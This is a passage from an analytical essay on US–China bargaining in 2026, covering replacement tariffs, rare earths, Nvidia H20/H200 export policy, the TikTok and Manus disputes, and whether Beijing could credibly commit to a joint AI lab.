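Trump announced the Section 122 tariff at a press conference shortly after the decision. The Levy Institute's *The US Supreme Court Rules and Future Prospects of Trump's Tariff Gambit* gives the rate as 10 per cent, and within days Taipei Times (2026) reported 15 per cent. The authority would expire in late July at either rate.

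The longer-lasting replacement took most of the year to propose. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity on 11 March and announced on 25 November that the policies of 14 economies were "unreasonable" and open to penalties (USTR (2026)). Most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20 per cent, including the forced-labour duty already in place, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Hearings open on 25 January 2027. By contrast, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 125 per cent in two days in April 2025.

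The 20 per cent ceiling copies the rate in the two governments' October 2025 truce, so Washington spent nine months rebuilding a legal basis for roughly the terms it already had. Officials call it an "agreement rate" and say it could rise depending on the talks (China Money Network, *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*, 2026). The tariff is therefore a threat again, though a slow one, and courts may intervene. Federal courts had already cut back the tariff programme twice in 2026 (Almazora, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, 2026).

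### Whether Beijing asked for more

The invented bargain predicts that Beijing should offer less, or demand more, once Washington loses a threat. Several observers expected this in February. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told reporters that the ruling put the "soybean card" back in China's hand, because China's promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans had rested on the tariff talks. He thought Xi Jinping's negotiators would push harder for advanced chips, an end to restrictions on Chinese companies, and less American support for Taiwan. In *The Supreme Court's Tariff Decision Could Affect Trump's China Negotiations*, Liu forecast a smaller effect. Future threats would need more time and procedure, so delay would become rational for Beijing but would bring only a "modest tactical advantage".

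Beijing's public response to the ruling was restrained. Its commerce ministry said it was making a "comprehensive assessment" and noted that Washington was preparing other measures. AP reported that analysts expected China to be careful about exploiting the ruling, since Trump had other ways to levy tariffs and both sides wanted to keep the truce. MLex's *After US Supreme Court tariff blow, China sees stability as leverage* (2026) argues that Beijing saw the ruling as an opportunity but not a decisive shift.

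The months after the ruling are hard to read as a gain for China. Trump had agreed to sell China more powerful chips more than two months before the ruling. In September the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides had extended the truce and would give some goods preferential tariffs, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*. The two governments put the extension into effect in November. Beijing prolonged its pause on port fees, on export controls against 16 American entities and on measures against 11 other companies, while Washington kept suspending a rule that would extend export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted firms, according to Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. That suspension was part of the 2025 truce, so it was not a new concession either.

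The length of Beijing's November extension does fit Liu's forecast. It lasts only two months, to about 10 January, two weeks before the American hearings open. Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026) quotes Chinese tariff officials as saying they would adjust their countermeasures if Section 301 duties replaced the invalid ones. When Washington proposed those duties, Beijing called overcapacity "a false issue", according to Stan (2026), in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*. If Beijing had expected quick and painful punishment, it would probably have been slower to keep its own retaliation ready. But Washington also wanted time to finish its investigation, so a short extension suited both governments.

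Comparing China's behaviour before and after February would also miss any effect that came earlier. A trade court and a federal appeals court had both ruled against the tariffs in 2025, before the October truce, so Chinese negotiators may have discounted the tariff threat months before the Supreme Court removed it.

The tariff threat was also weaker by then because Chinese exporters had found other markets. By December 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of China's exports, half its share in 2018. Greer said after the ruling that American tariffs on China still averaged 40 per cent without the emergency law, but Morgan Stanley estimated 24 per cent.

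### Rare earths

China's threat to restrict rare earth exports complicates the comparison most. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which American factories need for magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 Beijing answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and in October it announced much wider controls. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. At the end of that month the two leaders agreed to the truce, and Beijing suspended the October controls.

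In the earlier invented example, American sanctions made failed talks 20 points worse for Beijing and 10 points worse for Washington. Suppose that Beijing also threatens to cut off rare earths, which would make them 20 points worse for Washington and 10 points worse for Beijing, and that each side would carry out its threat if talks failed.

| Threats in play | Lowest share Washington accepts | Highest share Beijing accepts | American share agreed |
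|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| American only | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Both | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Both, with the American one at half strength | 15 | 90 | 52.5 |
| Chinese only | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Beijing's discovery that it could restrict rare earth supplies had already cut Washington's share from 60 to 55. If the replacement tariffs are half as threatening as the old ones, the ruling cuts it further, to 52.5. In this example, the ruling causes a third of Washington's 7.5-point loss since the start of 2025, though someone who saw only the total might blame the judges for all of it. Real talks do not produce a single number, and a shift of 2.5 points would be undetectable in them.

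Washington answered the rare-earth threat with export restrictions as well as tariffs. Beijing agreed in 2025 to restore supplies after the United States cut off chip design software, jet engines and aircraft parts, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Those restrictions do not rest on a power to tax, so the ruling left them in place.

The decision may even have made American promises more credible in one respect. Trump's emergency tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements, so a partner that made a deal could still face a new tariff the following week. A president who must investigate for months before imposing a tariff can make a somewhat more reliable promise. No Chinese official appears to have said that this mattered, and Beijing has plenty of other reasons to doubt American promises.

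### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within the Biden administration's export limits. The H200 is much more powerful, though a generation behind the chips Nvidia sells to Americans. The US government changed its policy on exporting both.

| Date | American policy | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | |
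| July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20 | Regulators summon Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" |
| August 2025 | Asks Nvidia for 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China | Officials discourage firms from buying |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow the H200, for a 25 per cent cut | |
| May 2026 | Approves purchases by about ten Chinese firms | No deliveries by late May |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese firms' use of chips in data centres abroad | Few H200 orders |

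The first halt to H20 sales left about $2.5 billion of Nvidia's chips undelivered in one quarter and could have cost the company a further $8 billion in the next, according to Fudan University. American officials tied the reversal in July to the release of Chinese rare-earth magnets. So Beijing did give something up for the H20, but it was a restriction that it had imposed three months earlier.

The May approvals let each firm buy up to 75,000 H200s, or about 750,000 if ten firms bought their full allowance. They bought very few. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should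 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this was because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind.

Trump had made a similar claim in May, saying China had not bought the chips "because they chose not to". The Fudan scholars object that this confuses cause and effect. The American rules of January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and the US government to receive a share of the revenue. Chinese buyers worried that someone might tamper with the chips on the way, and agreeing to the terms would have meant accepting Washington's authority over their supply.

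The transit rule probably exists for a domestic legal reason. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as Roberts pointed out in the tariff case, so a direct charge on chips leaving for China would invite a lawsuit. If the chips enter the United States first, the government can charge a tariff on them as imports. The revenue share also helped Trump present the sales to Americans as a good bargain. The transit rule and the revenue share both addressed American concerns, but they made the H200 less attractive to its intended Chinese buyers.

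### Four bills and no statute

Many members of Congress, from both parties, opposed the sales or wanted tighter control of them.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it had got by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips before a maker could sell them to China | Passed the Senate inside the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December |
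| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales | Cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42–2 in January 2026 |
| Senator Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill | Require location tracking on advanced chips and reports of diversion | A similar House bill cleared the same committee by 42–0 in March, and the Senate's draft defence bill included Cotton's |
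| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines, and impose American controls if they refuse | Cleared the same committee in the spring, and the Senate's draft defence bill included a similar measure |

Only the AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress reject a particular sale, a power something like the Senate's in the hypothetical bargain. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Cotton's bill would have attached conditions to sales, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines rather than finished chips. The measures that came closest to becoming law in 2026 therefore left Trump free to allow sales of the H200.

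Committee votes of 42–2 and 42–0 did not change that, because a president can license a chip unless Congress passes a law to stop him, whereas a treaty fails if 34 senators vote against it. He can also veto that law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Opponents can get around this by attaching their bill to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, but the leaders who write the final text can quietly drop it.

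### Nvidia and the November rule

Nvidia lobbied those leaders hard. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025, while negotiators were deciding what to keep in the defence bill. The company argued that the shortage the GAIN AI Act was meant to solve did not exist. Microsoft supported the act because it would have moved the company's data centres up the queue for chips. In May 2026 Huang boarded Trump's plane to Beijing during a refuelling stop in Alaska.

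In September an industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the next defence bill. It wrote that "merely creating the impression" of government control over American technology was harmful. Roll Call noted that Anthropic, unlike other big AI firms, was not lobbying against the bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set export policy, rather than leaving it to talks attended by technology executives.

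Schelling's buyer made a bet that limited his own options, whereas the Trump administration tried to keep the president's options open. The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke out against the AI Overwatch Act. Because Beijing could see this opposition, it was harder for Trump to claim that Congress would never let him offer more.

The executive branch tightened chip controls on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies 90 days to obtain them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Commerce skipped the usual public comment period. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes,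 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

A scandal is a simpler explanation for the rule's timing than pressure from Congress, which may also have contributed. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom some American officials suspected of spying, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the scandal's influence. So officials had probably wanted the rule for some time, and Huang's resignation removed its best-connected opponent. The administration was still divided over chip sales, and officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan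 Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

### A higher price or a doubtful offer

If congressional resistance had strengthened the US bargaining position, as Schelling described, Beijing should have paid more for the same chips. The US government's share of Nvidia's sales revenue did rise from 15 per cent on the H20 to 25 per cent on the H200 while Congress was debating the GAIN AI Act. But the H200 is a better chip, and the money comes from Nvidia, so the share works more like one of Putnam's side-payments, which win support at home, than like a concession from China.

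Domestic resistance may have limited what Trump offered China. In August 2025 he talked publicly of selling it a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer line. More than a year later, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and credited Trump's "very firm line". Members of Congress had opposed selling anything better, as had officials such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to leap ahead. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most. Withholding Blackwell does not seem to have won any extra concessions from Beijing in return for the H200.

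Doubt about the offer is easier to find. Suppose a Chinese firm would gain 10 points from building on H200s instead of Chinese chips if supplies lasted. If Washington cut them off after the firm had neglected the Chinese alternative, it would lose 30. With a probability p that supplies last, buying pays only if

10p > 30(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.75. A bill could push p below that level without ever passing, since buyers only have to think that it might. Democrats, who have pressed for tighter controls, also did well in the November midterms.

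But Chinese buyers had seen the administration itself stop H20 sales overnight in April 2025, so p was low before most of these bills existed. Beijing also had its own reason to discourage purchases, because Chinese-made AI chips took more than 41 per cent of the domestic market in 2025 and every H200 order would have taken business from their makers. Low orders alone would therefore not show whether buyers feared Congress, feared Trump, disliked the testing rule or were obeying their own government.

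The tariff case therefore fits the model's prediction about threats only loosely. Beijing behaved like a government under somewhat less time pressure, but the truce, the substitute tariffs and the rare earths could each explain that. The chip case barely tests the prediction about concessions, because no statute ever fixed the terms that Trump could offer. It also exposes a weakness in the invented bargain, where every point China loses goes to Washington. The testing and transit rules reduced the H200's value to Chinese buyers but brought the American side little revenue, since few chips were sold.

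A joint lab would run into the same difficulty over computing power. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to run about equal amounts, and the quickest way to achieve that would be to sell or lend American chips to China. The Fudan scholars doubt that China would build critical infrastructure on a foreign supply it considers unstable, even if the United States offered the chips. Congress would also have more control over a joint lab than it had over the H200 sales, because a president would need a new law to pay for the lab, whereas Trump's critics needed one to stop the sales.

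## TikTok and Manus: what Beijing can deliver and withhold

The disputes over TikTok and Manus only partly support the view of many observers that Beijing could deliver whatever it signed. They hold that view because Donald Trump would need Congress to fund a joint lab, and Congress could refuse, while nobody expects China's legislature to deny Xi Jinping the formal approvals he would need. In the fight over TikTok, Chinese officials used an export licence to make themselves a party to a private sale. In 2026 they made Meta, the owner of Facebook, give up Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved to Singapore. Both times Beijing obstructed a transfer of technology to Americans, but a joint lab would require it to make one.

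### Who approves a treaty in Beijing

China concludes treaties under its Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, 1990), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in Chinese and English. The State Council, China's cabinet, conducts the negotiations. A signed agreement then takes one of three routes.

| Route | Who decides | Which agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Political treaties, borders, extradition, anything that conflicts with Chinese law, and anything the parties agree to ratify |
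| Approval | The State Council | Others that the State Council or the parties mark for approval |
| Filing | Nobody, since officials only send in a copy | The rest, including many that a single ministry signs |

A joint lab would probably need ratification, because Chinese law requires a licence to export some technologies and a promise to share DeepSeek's methods with Americans might well conflict with that law. The two governments could also require ratification in the text of the agreement.

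The Standing Committee has about 170 members and does the legislature's work between the full Congress's annual sessions, which last around ten days. It has never voted down a treaty. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, only one bill has ever failed there, an amendment to the highway law, and members have shelved four others, most recently in 2017. They sometimes soften what they pass, as they did with a 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations. But on major issues, the Communist Party requires them to ask its leadership for instructions.

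The important decision comes before a treaty is signed, when Chinese leaders settle their disagreements out of public view. An American president, by contrast, signs and then finds out what the Senate will accept. Under Chinese rules in force since January 2023, officials must report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them. The same rules bar local governments from making treaties without special authority, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022). Chinese provinces also have no constitutional powers of their own like those Texas used to defy a treaty in the Medellín case.

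China can ratify treaties quickly when its leadership wants to. The Standing Committee approved a United Nations treaty on protecting the high seas in October 2025 (Caixin, *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty*, 2025). The United States signed the treaty on the same day as China in 2023 but has not ratified it.

The leadership can also sign a treaty and leave it unratified. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. In March 1999 President Jiang Zemin said the treaty would go to the legislature "very soon", according to the Acronym Institute. That October the US Senate rejected it. Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms control official, then said that ratification was "only a matter of time" but that American approval would "facilitate" it, The Independent reported. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still promising to "promote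 the ratification" in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010). Thirty years after signing, China is still among the nine states that have signed but not ratified the treaty, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

*US can untie the nuclear knot* (China Daily, 2014) blamed American behaviour for the Chinese legislature's hesitation, noting that the United States had carried out 1,032 tests and China 45. But the legislature follows the leadership's instructions, so the delay was the leadership's choice. Leaving the vote pending let Chinese leaders wait for Washington without refusing the treaty.

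### The TikTok law and the algorithm rule

TikTok's American business grew out of Musical.ly, an app that the Chinese company ByteDance bought in 2017. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations after a review by the committee that screens foreign investment. He also tried to ban the app under IEEPA, the emergency law he later used for tariffs. Federal judges blocked the ban that autumn because the law does not let a president restrict the exchange of informational materials. Biden revoked the ban order in 2021.

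Beijing responded to the order to sell within two weeks. On 28 August 2020 it revised its list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence to add the use of data analysis to recommend personalised content. That describes TikTok's main asset, the algorithm that chooses which video a user sees next. ByteDance said it would follow the rule and applied for a licence. In September Trump gave his "blessing" to a deal with Oracle and Walmart, but it never closed.

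The new rule gave Beijing a veto over a sale between a private company and private buyers. Washington had been threatening ByteDance, and after 28 August it also had to satisfy the Chinese government. The rule did not tie Beijing's hands in Schelling's sense, since the government that wrote it could also grant the licence.

Congress then passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025, and otherwise barring app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app. ByteDance argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline, citing the data TikTok held on roughly 170 million American users, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*.

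By Schelling's reasoning, Washington's bargaining position was very strong, because Congress had set the terms by statute and the courts had upheld the law. But Trump returned to office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then postponed enforcement in four more orders.

A TikTok deal was close in early April 2025, when Trump announced his tariffs. ByteDance then told the White House that Beijing would not approve it until the two governments had talked about trade, according to press reports. Trump told reporters that China would approve the sale "in 15 minutes" if he cut the tariffs a little. In September, negotiators in Madrid agreed on a framework, which a Chinese official said included licensing the algorithm. The joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States began work on 22 January 2026.

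| Subject | What Congress required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's stake | Below 20 per cent | 19.9 per cent |
| The algorithm | No cooperation with ByteDance in operating it | The venture uses a licensed copy and retrains it on American users' data |
| Deadline | 19 January 2025, with one possible extension of up to 90 days | 22 January 2026 |

ByteDance's stake was just under the statutory limit, which anyone could check. The terms on the algorithm are much harder to reconcile with the statute, which lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies. A limit set by Congress therefore binds a president only as far as he enforces it or someone can take him to court, and Beijing had a year to watch Trump leave the law unenforced.

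Beijing's gains from withholding approval are less certain. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm, which Chinese officials had said since 2020 they would protect. Trump lowered tariffs on China later in 2025, but as part of a truce that also covered rare earths, soybeans and port fees, so nobody can attribute a particular cut to TikTok. China's position also had a weakness. If the talks had failed and Trump had enforced the law, ByteDance would have lost its American business, and Beijing would have had no sale left to block by refusing a licence.

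### The Manus order

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human help. Its founders started a company in Beijing in 2022 and added one in Singapore about a year later. In mid-2025 they moved the headquarters and most of the Chinese staff to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining the US company Meta, for a price that press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

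In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check the sale of Manus against rules on exports, data and overseas investment. But the decision came from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency. On 27 April its office for security review of foreign investment prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. The NDRC gave no reasons, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence.

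Beijing's power to block the Manus deal rests on a law that covers investment foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Regulations from 2021 let officials review a foreign takeover of a business in key technologies and, if it has already happened, order the owners to undo it. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that "control" can mean as little as a material influence over a company's staff or technology. The NDRC prohibited the purchase of the "Manus project", a phrase that names no company. Chambers infers that officials considered the Chinese origins of the technology and the team and ignored where the founders had registered their firm.

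Many lawyers had expected officials to use export controls on Manus, as they had with TikTok, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. But China's export control list may not have covered Manus. Chambers notes that the list's entries on speech technology and AI interfaces cover only products designed for Chinese and minority languages, and Manus sold mostly to foreigners. An investment order can also apply to a deal that has already closed, unlike the refusal of an export licence.

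Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision, in court or before another agency. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge the Pentagon's measures in two courts and win in one of them. The owners of Manus could only bargain with officials beforehand, and Chambers thinks some talks of this kind must have failed.

Beijing also had leverage over Manus, a Singapore company, through its co-founders. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported that Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao had been barred from leaving China since March. Chambers, relying on The Wall Street Journal, describes official advice to stay rather than a formal ban, a difference that probably mattered little to the founders. The commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

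The order worked, though slowly. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later, the Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a $2 billion buyback plan, with Tencent among the buyers. In August Manus said it was becoming independent again and would delete some user data. In October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Chinese and other investors (AsiaOne, 2026, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars).

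Meta had already built some of the technology into its own products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Even if Meta deleted the data and returned the shares, its engineers would still know what they learned in four months. Similarly, if a joint lab failed, neither Beijing nor Washington could take back the methods that DeepSeek and OpenAI had shared.

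The Decoder also reported that observers saw the order as a bargaining chip for Trump's visit to Beijing two weeks later. If so, Beijing did not trade it, because the separation went ahead all summer. Beijing seems to have had less reason to make a deal than it did over TikTok, when ByteDance stood to lose its business in the United States. Without a deal on Manus, the technology and the engineers stayed within Beijing's reach, which was apparently what it wanted.

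### Steering companies without seizing them

Beijing can undo a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one, so it could presumably take over DeepSeek. The Cairo Review argued in June 2026 that it would rather not, because it can already get most of what it wants. Officials decide which models companies may offer to the public, influence which firms get computing power and state contracts, and can tell a company what they expect. If they wanted more, they would probably next compel access to models and establish a Party presence inside the firm, with formal seizure as a last resort.

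The Cairo Review lists conditions that might push Beijing further. One is a lab that becomes indispensable and resists official guidance. Others are a serious accident, a military crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on firms with other priorities, and a loss of control over computing power, for example because Chinese labs rely on foreign data centres. A joint lab could create the first condition by itself, since the deal would make DeepSeek indispensable as soon as Xi signed it.

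The argument against seizing a frontier lab is that such labs depend on a small number of engineers who expect good pay and freedom to experiment. A state-run lab that lost them could fall behind even with the best computers in the country. Beijing can make it hard for engineers to go abroad, but it is much harder to stop them from moving to another Chinese company or doing mediocre work. Washington would have the same trouble with OpenAI's staff, who could leave more easily.

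Chinese companies also resist the state when it asks for much less than their training methods. Asia Society reports that firms have obstructed efforts by the National Data Administration, which Beijing created in 2023, to find out what data they hold.

The Manus order also has drawbacks, mostly for future founders. "If you start in China, you stay in China," said Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Someone with a good idea may therefore start in Singapore or California instead. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, conceded that the order was unusual in its timing and force. It also assured readers that AI companies could still go abroad,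 which suggests that people were worried they could not.

Manus is weak evidence of damage, because its annualised revenue grew from about $100 million to about $500 million between the sale and June 2026. The companies that founders will now start elsewhere would be better evidence, but nobody can count them.

### The people who can judge a model

Beijing would need more than control over companies to keep its side of a joint-lab agreement. Someone would also have to judge whether DeepSeek and OpenAI had each contributed their best work. Asia Society finds that in China the officials with the authority and the people with the expertise mostly work in different places.

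| Body | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represent China in AI talks | Technical staff, and rank over other ministries |
| Commerce ministry | License exports, negotiate trade | The last word in sensitive cases |
| NDRC | Block deals, plan investment | A focus on the risks of frontier models |
| Cyberspace Administration | Register models and require security assessments | Authority over military and industrial uses |
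| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Test models | Any power over companies |

In the Manus case, the commerce ministry, which also bargains with Washington over tariffs, publicly opened the inquiry, but the NDRC decided it. An American negotiator who had reached an understanding with commerce officials in February would have gained little from it by April.

China has an AI safety network, which its members set up in early 2025. The network leaves testing to its member institutes, which lack the close access to companies that American government testers have. Another capable institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American blacklist, so Washington could not easily accept it as an inspector.

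If DeepSeek's engineers kept their best training method to themselves, the foreign ministry would not notice, and the joint lab could not order them to share it even if it noticed. China would then have broken the agreement without any leader deciding to, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Putnam expected it mainly where power is divided, but it could also happen in China, where leaders do not share power with a body like the US Senate but depend on subordinates who know more than they do.

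If DeepSeek held back against Beijing's wishes, Washington would probably not believe that Beijing had tried to make it comply. American officials who think Beijing controls its companies would assume that Beijing had told DeepSeek to hold back, and would mistake an honest failure for cheating. When an American court blocks a president, by contrast, foreign governments can read the ruling.

### Limits that outsiders cannot see

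Chinese leaders also face pressures that are not written into law. One comes from the security agencies, which would have to let DeepSeek's researchers work every day with Americans, some of whom they would take for spies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Asia Society, neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry can direct the security services or the armed forces. Xi could overrule the security services, but he also relies on them to tell him whether the Americans are cheating.

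Beijing has another reason for caution, because it has been the junior partner in a project like this before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build a nuclear weapon and to supply a sample bomb. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the bomb, and the next year it recalled more than a thousand experts working in China. Chinese scientists named their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. A joint lab that depended on American chips would expose China to the same kind of loss, and the halt to H20 chip sales in April 2025 gave Chinese officials a recent example.

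Public opinion is the third pressure. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss explains how Beijing uses it by allowing some nationalist protests and stopping others. Street protests are risky for the Party because a crowd that gathers against foreigners can turn on the government, and it becomes harder to disperse as it grows. Leaders who allow a protest accept that risk and make it politically damaging for themselves to give way, and foreign governments can see this. They can show that they want room to compromise by preventing one.

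Weiss compares two crises with the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the Chinese authorities let students besiege American diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, they kept students off the streets, and the two governments settled the matter in less than two weeks. In Putnam's terms, Beijing chose a smaller win-set in 1999 than in 2001.

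By tolerating protest, Chinese negotiators can show that their hands are tied, which Putnam doubted dictatorships could do convincingly. But this seems to be of limited use in talks over a joint lab. Under Xi, the government has rarely tolerated protests on the scale of those in 1999 or the anti-Japanese marches of 2012. Online anger is a weaker signal because everyone knows censors can remove it quickly. People are also less likely to march over the division of computing power than over the bombing of an embassy.

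Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of public promises in survey experiments published in 2019. Chinese respondents disapproved when their government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing. But they approved of vague tough talk that led to no action, and of restraint when officials justified it by the prospect of future success. If these attitudes carry over to technology, Xi could denounce American pressure and then sign a merger, as long as state media presented it as a step towards Chinese strength. The public would then be a weak limit on Xi, and American negotiators would be right to doubt any Chinese claim to the contrary.

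### Promises that nobody at home can enforce

A leader who can make a promise without anyone's approval can usually break it the same way. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the classic argument for this in 1989, using the English Crown's borrowing. Kings before 1688 often failed to repay loans, so lenders were wary of them. After Parliament gained control of taxes and spending, the Crown could no longer default at will. Lenders were therefore willing to lend it more, and its debt grew more than tenfold within ten years.

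China has a formal safeguard against leaving treaties that the United States lacks. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. China's 1990 law requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining one, so the Standing Committee would have to vote before China left a ratified joint-lab treaty. But the Standing Committee has never rejected a treaty the leadership wanted, so it is unlikely to block a withdrawal.

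China's trade record gives reason to doubt that it will deliver what it promises. In the agreement of January 2020, Beijing promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, and the economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra. The pandemic was partly to blame, and many economists had called the targets unrealistic from the start. Beijing could agree to them easily because no legislature had to approve them, while a government that needed its importers' votes might have refused.

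By contrast, China's conduct on nuclear testing suggests that Beijing can keep an agreement for decades if the terms continue to suit it, with or without a ratification vote. China has announced no test since July 1996, although it never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and American officials have suspected it of small secret tests. The most likely reason for this restraint is that renewed testing would help the United States and others at least as much as it would help China.

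Xi's long hold on power also works in Beijing's favour. In 2018 the full National People's Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi can therefore expect to live with the consequences of a deal, whereas Trump must leave office in January 2029. But Xi is 73, has named no successor, and has weakened the colleagues who might once have held a leader to an agreement. Jessica Weeks (2008) found that autocracies' threats are about as credible as those of democracies when other members of the elite can punish the leader for backing down, but that regimes built around one person were the exception. Her finding concerns threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises.

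In the invented bargain, suppose Beijing keeps its side with probability 0.75, and Washington loses 30 points if Beijing breaches because it has already shared OpenAI's models. The lowest share Washington will accept then rises from 40 to 50, just as Beijing's ceiling fell from 70 to 60 when the American companies might not comply. If both doubts apply and are independent, neither side loses anything when both fail to deliver, but each side gains only when both deliver, which happens with probability 0.75², or about 0.56.

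| Who may fail to deliver | Lowest share Washington accepts | Highest share Beijing accepts | American share agreed | Each side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| American companies | 40 | 60 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Beijing | 50 | 70 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Both | 50 | 60 | 55 | 2.8 |

In the last row the two doubts have opposite effects on the terms and cancel out, so the split looks as fair as it did at the start, but four-fifths of the benefit is gone. A Senate minimum of 60 would now prevent a deal, because Beijing would gain nothing from one. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, may have something like this in mind when he judges that binding agreements with real teeth are "probably not possible right now" (Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*).

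If Washington stopped doubting Beijing's word, the bargain would move from the last row to the second, and Beijing's expected gain would rise from 2.8 points to 7.5. Beijing can't achieve this through its own courts or legislature, because the leadership can overrule them. It would have to put something valuable where it could not take it back, for instance by letting DeepSeek's leading researchers and their computers move to a third country. Singapore would be an obvious choice, but the Manus order showed that Beijing can still reach a company that moves there.

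## The US–China talks on advanced AI in 2026

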